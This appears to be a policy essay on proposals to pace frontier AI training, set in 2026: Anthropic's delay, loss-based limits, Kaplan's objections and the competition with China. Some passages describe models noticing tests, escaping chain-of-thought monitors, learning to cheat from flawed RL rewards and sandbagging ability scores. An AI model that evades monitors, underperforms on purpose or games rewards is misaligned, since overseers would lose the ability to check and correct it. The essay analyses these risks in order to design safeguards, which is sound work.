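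The delay sets Anthropic back somewhat less than six weeks because small-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the run will start with methods about 13% more efficient than in November.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's three latest internal models date from August, September and November, so it finishes a new one roughly every six weeks. Under the proposed law, its capability researchers would always be working with a model one or two generations behind its newest.

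By late November, OpenAI must have resumed at least part of the work it paused in September. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* describes as the latest frontier model, and it had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. Anthropic had also kept releasing models, though Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that general release of new frontier models is now on hold until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

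Siegler lists the cynical explanations for such pauses: the labs want to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or save scarce chips. The last has some support. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much compute. A lab can be both short of chips and worried about its models, and these announcements don't show which mattered more.

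### Pachocki's proposal

In the essay that OpenAI published with its loss curve, Jakub Pachocki asks labs to agree on a first limit, based on pre-training loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He thinks AI will also speed up safety research, but probably not enough to keep pace with pre-training.

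Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not formally propose a limit there. If labs did choose 0.70, OpenAI's newest model would be 0.032 above it. Closing that gap would take about two and a half months at the pace METR fitted to the 2026 models, or nearly eight months at the average pace since GPT-4. The labs would therefore have to agree on a limit and a milestone during 2027, possibly by February.

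OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, backs the idea and also calls for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. They write that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. InfoCom points out that they do not say who would enforce the limits.

### Kaplan's objections

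Kaplan agrees that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he objects to basing a limit on loss because loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL. For instance, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

The same cap would have had little other effect until 2026. If thezvi is right that the chart shows OpenAI's base models barely changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the cap would have allowed nearly everything the company released in those years, including all its early reasoning models. It would then have blocked the stronger base models of 2026, the ones that worry Pachocki. His proposal also includes "other measurements", so the example is evidence against a cap on loss alone, but not against a combined limit.

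Kaplan also objects that labs could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test differ from that of the training data. These changes wouldn't necessarily harm the model after RL, and customers don't pay for low pre-training loss. Lowering an ability score would be harder, because the lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.

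Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a capable model can have a high loss. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A subtler version is easy to construct. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69, and on one token in 200 it gives the correct token a probability about 160,000 times too low. Each of those tokens adds about 12 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.06 and the lab reports 0.75. Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to see whether the missing skill returns.

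Kaplan also thinks a cap on pre-training would push labs towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to cheat. In the company's automated audits, a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Among four models from the same round of post-training, scores fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

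Kaplan accepts that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. And the comparison doesn't test the choice a cap would create, which is between a strong base model with light RL and a weak base model with heavy RL at the same level of ability.

OpenAI has found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan agrees and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to, but he says the models used as monitors can get stronger too. Pachocki and Kaplan are therefore worried about different stages of training, and each has evidence from his own lab. Limiting only one stage would encourage labs to do more of the other.

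Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside other measures. Faisal lists an ability score taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External evaluators working inside the labs would check the results.

### Four things a limit could apply to

Existing laws set thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Crossing these thresholds brings legal duties but doesn't stop a lab from training. Before most of these rules took effect, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were assuming more capable models would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning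 to reasoning.

Kaplan goes further and says a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a training run. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would help for a while. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or in about 15 months if they improve sixfold.

The table compares training compute with three alternatives:

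| Limit on | Who can check it | Effect of better algorithms | How a lab could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | The lab and its data-centre operator; outsiders can only estimate | The same ability takes fewer FLOP each year | Train on a larger model's outputs, or let the model reason for longer |
| Pre-training loss | Anyone with the base model and a secret test text | Better pre-training lowers the loss; better RL doesn't | Spoil predictions on the test, or move text prediction into the RL stage |
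| Ability score | Anyone, for released models; evaluators inside the lab, for the rest | Most gains raise the score until models near full marks | Report results from a weaker setting, or train the model to underperform |
| Research compute | Chip suppliers, for the total; evaluators inside the lab, for the split | Each chip yields more progress | Label capability research as safety research |

Even if Kaplan's objections are right, a regulator could apply a loss limit to a run before it starts, because a lab can forecast loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A lab can get an ability score only once it has the model, and by then the model may already be helping with research and someone could steal it.

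Ability scores track what people fear more closely than compute does, and Amodei prefers limits based on them to caps on compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants authorities to block models above certain ability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and he does not suggest any values.

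An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. This matters for a rule that limits how many points models may improve each year, but less for a fixed ceiling, which only requires the index to rank models correctly. Kaplan's argument that labs won't fake low scores is weakest for internal models, because no customer would notice.

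A limit on research compute would slow the search for better methods as well as training runs, but only a severe limit would slow that search much. In Karthik Tadepalli's model, where progress depends on research compute to the power 0.45, halving the compute slows progress by only 27%. To halve progress, a lab would have to cut its research compute by almost 80%. The effect would be larger if AI did much of the research, since AI labour also needs chips. Enforcing the limit would require someone to check how the lab divides its chips, and Anthropic dropped a plan for METR to check this.

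Larsen and colleagues say all these limits share a problem they call overhang. Suppose a loss cap holds for a year while researchers keep finding better algorithms and suppliers keep delivering chips. At Epoch's rates, the lab could then start a run with over 13 times the effective compute of its last one and make up most of the lost year at once. A competitor that stole the unused methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic research as well. They also think current base models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a loss cap might not prevent the outcome they fear most.

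They still support the cap because it would gain time and could lead to stricter rules. Their support seems right if independent auditors enforce the cap and labs treat it as a first step. If the cap replaced limits on RL, Kaplan's third objection would become much more serious.

### Why a lab may not slow down alone

A lab with a three-month lead loses half of it in a six-week delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

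A lab in this position might gladly slow down if its rivals did, but refuse to go first. A binding agreement would solve this, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, since an agreement between rivals to hold back products resembles a cartel. Developers of open-weight models would also have to join, and Hindustan Times doubts that they or Anthropic would accept a shared cap.

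Checking compliance also reveals more than a loss curve does. An auditor looking for a spoiled test has to read the training algorithms and datasets, the things competitors would most like to see. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. thezvi writes that the labs have not fully delivered this because they have intellectual property to protect.

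Anthropic's stock-market listing adds legal constraints. Investors could challenge how the company calculated any figure it publishes. Anthropic told them in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi noticed. A listed company that promises to slow down has to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders, and may have misled them if it breaks the promise.

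The listing does make the delay itself more believable. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, among the risks in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. For this reason the piece, though otherwise scornful, accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

Amodei argues that good practice spreads despite competition. He says candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down, and those companies copy the practices. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. But evaluators cost a lab far less than a delayed run, and by early December no other lab had announced that it would postpone pre-training in response to Anthropic.

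### The case against pacing

Some opponents distrust the regulator more than the labs. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller firms, which partly answers this objection, but the objection still holds for a small firm that hopes to become a frontier lab.

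TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also draws the line between capability research, which is subject to the 14-day wait, and safety research, which is exempt. The products that earn money this quarter came out on schedule. These are good reasons to want outside checks, which Amodei also wants, but they don't show that slowing down is a mistake.

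Others object that pacing is too weak. thezvi thinks audits and risk reports will achieve little unless someone can act on them. He also finds no argument in Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for its claim that AI can be built safely. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in that essay, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone.

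Amodei himself treats competition from China as a limit on his plan. He writes that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six to seven months. If American labs worked at half speed for a year and Chinese labs kept their pace, at most a month of that lead would remain.

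ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would slow down if American labs held back releases, so the gap between them might stay the same or even widen. Chinese labs save time by distilling American models and copying proven methods, and without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Limits on American compute or AI-assisted research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

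In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the US to slow down. None gave a clear answer, and she infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, no lead would be large enough to permit a slowdown, whichever limit the labs agreed on.
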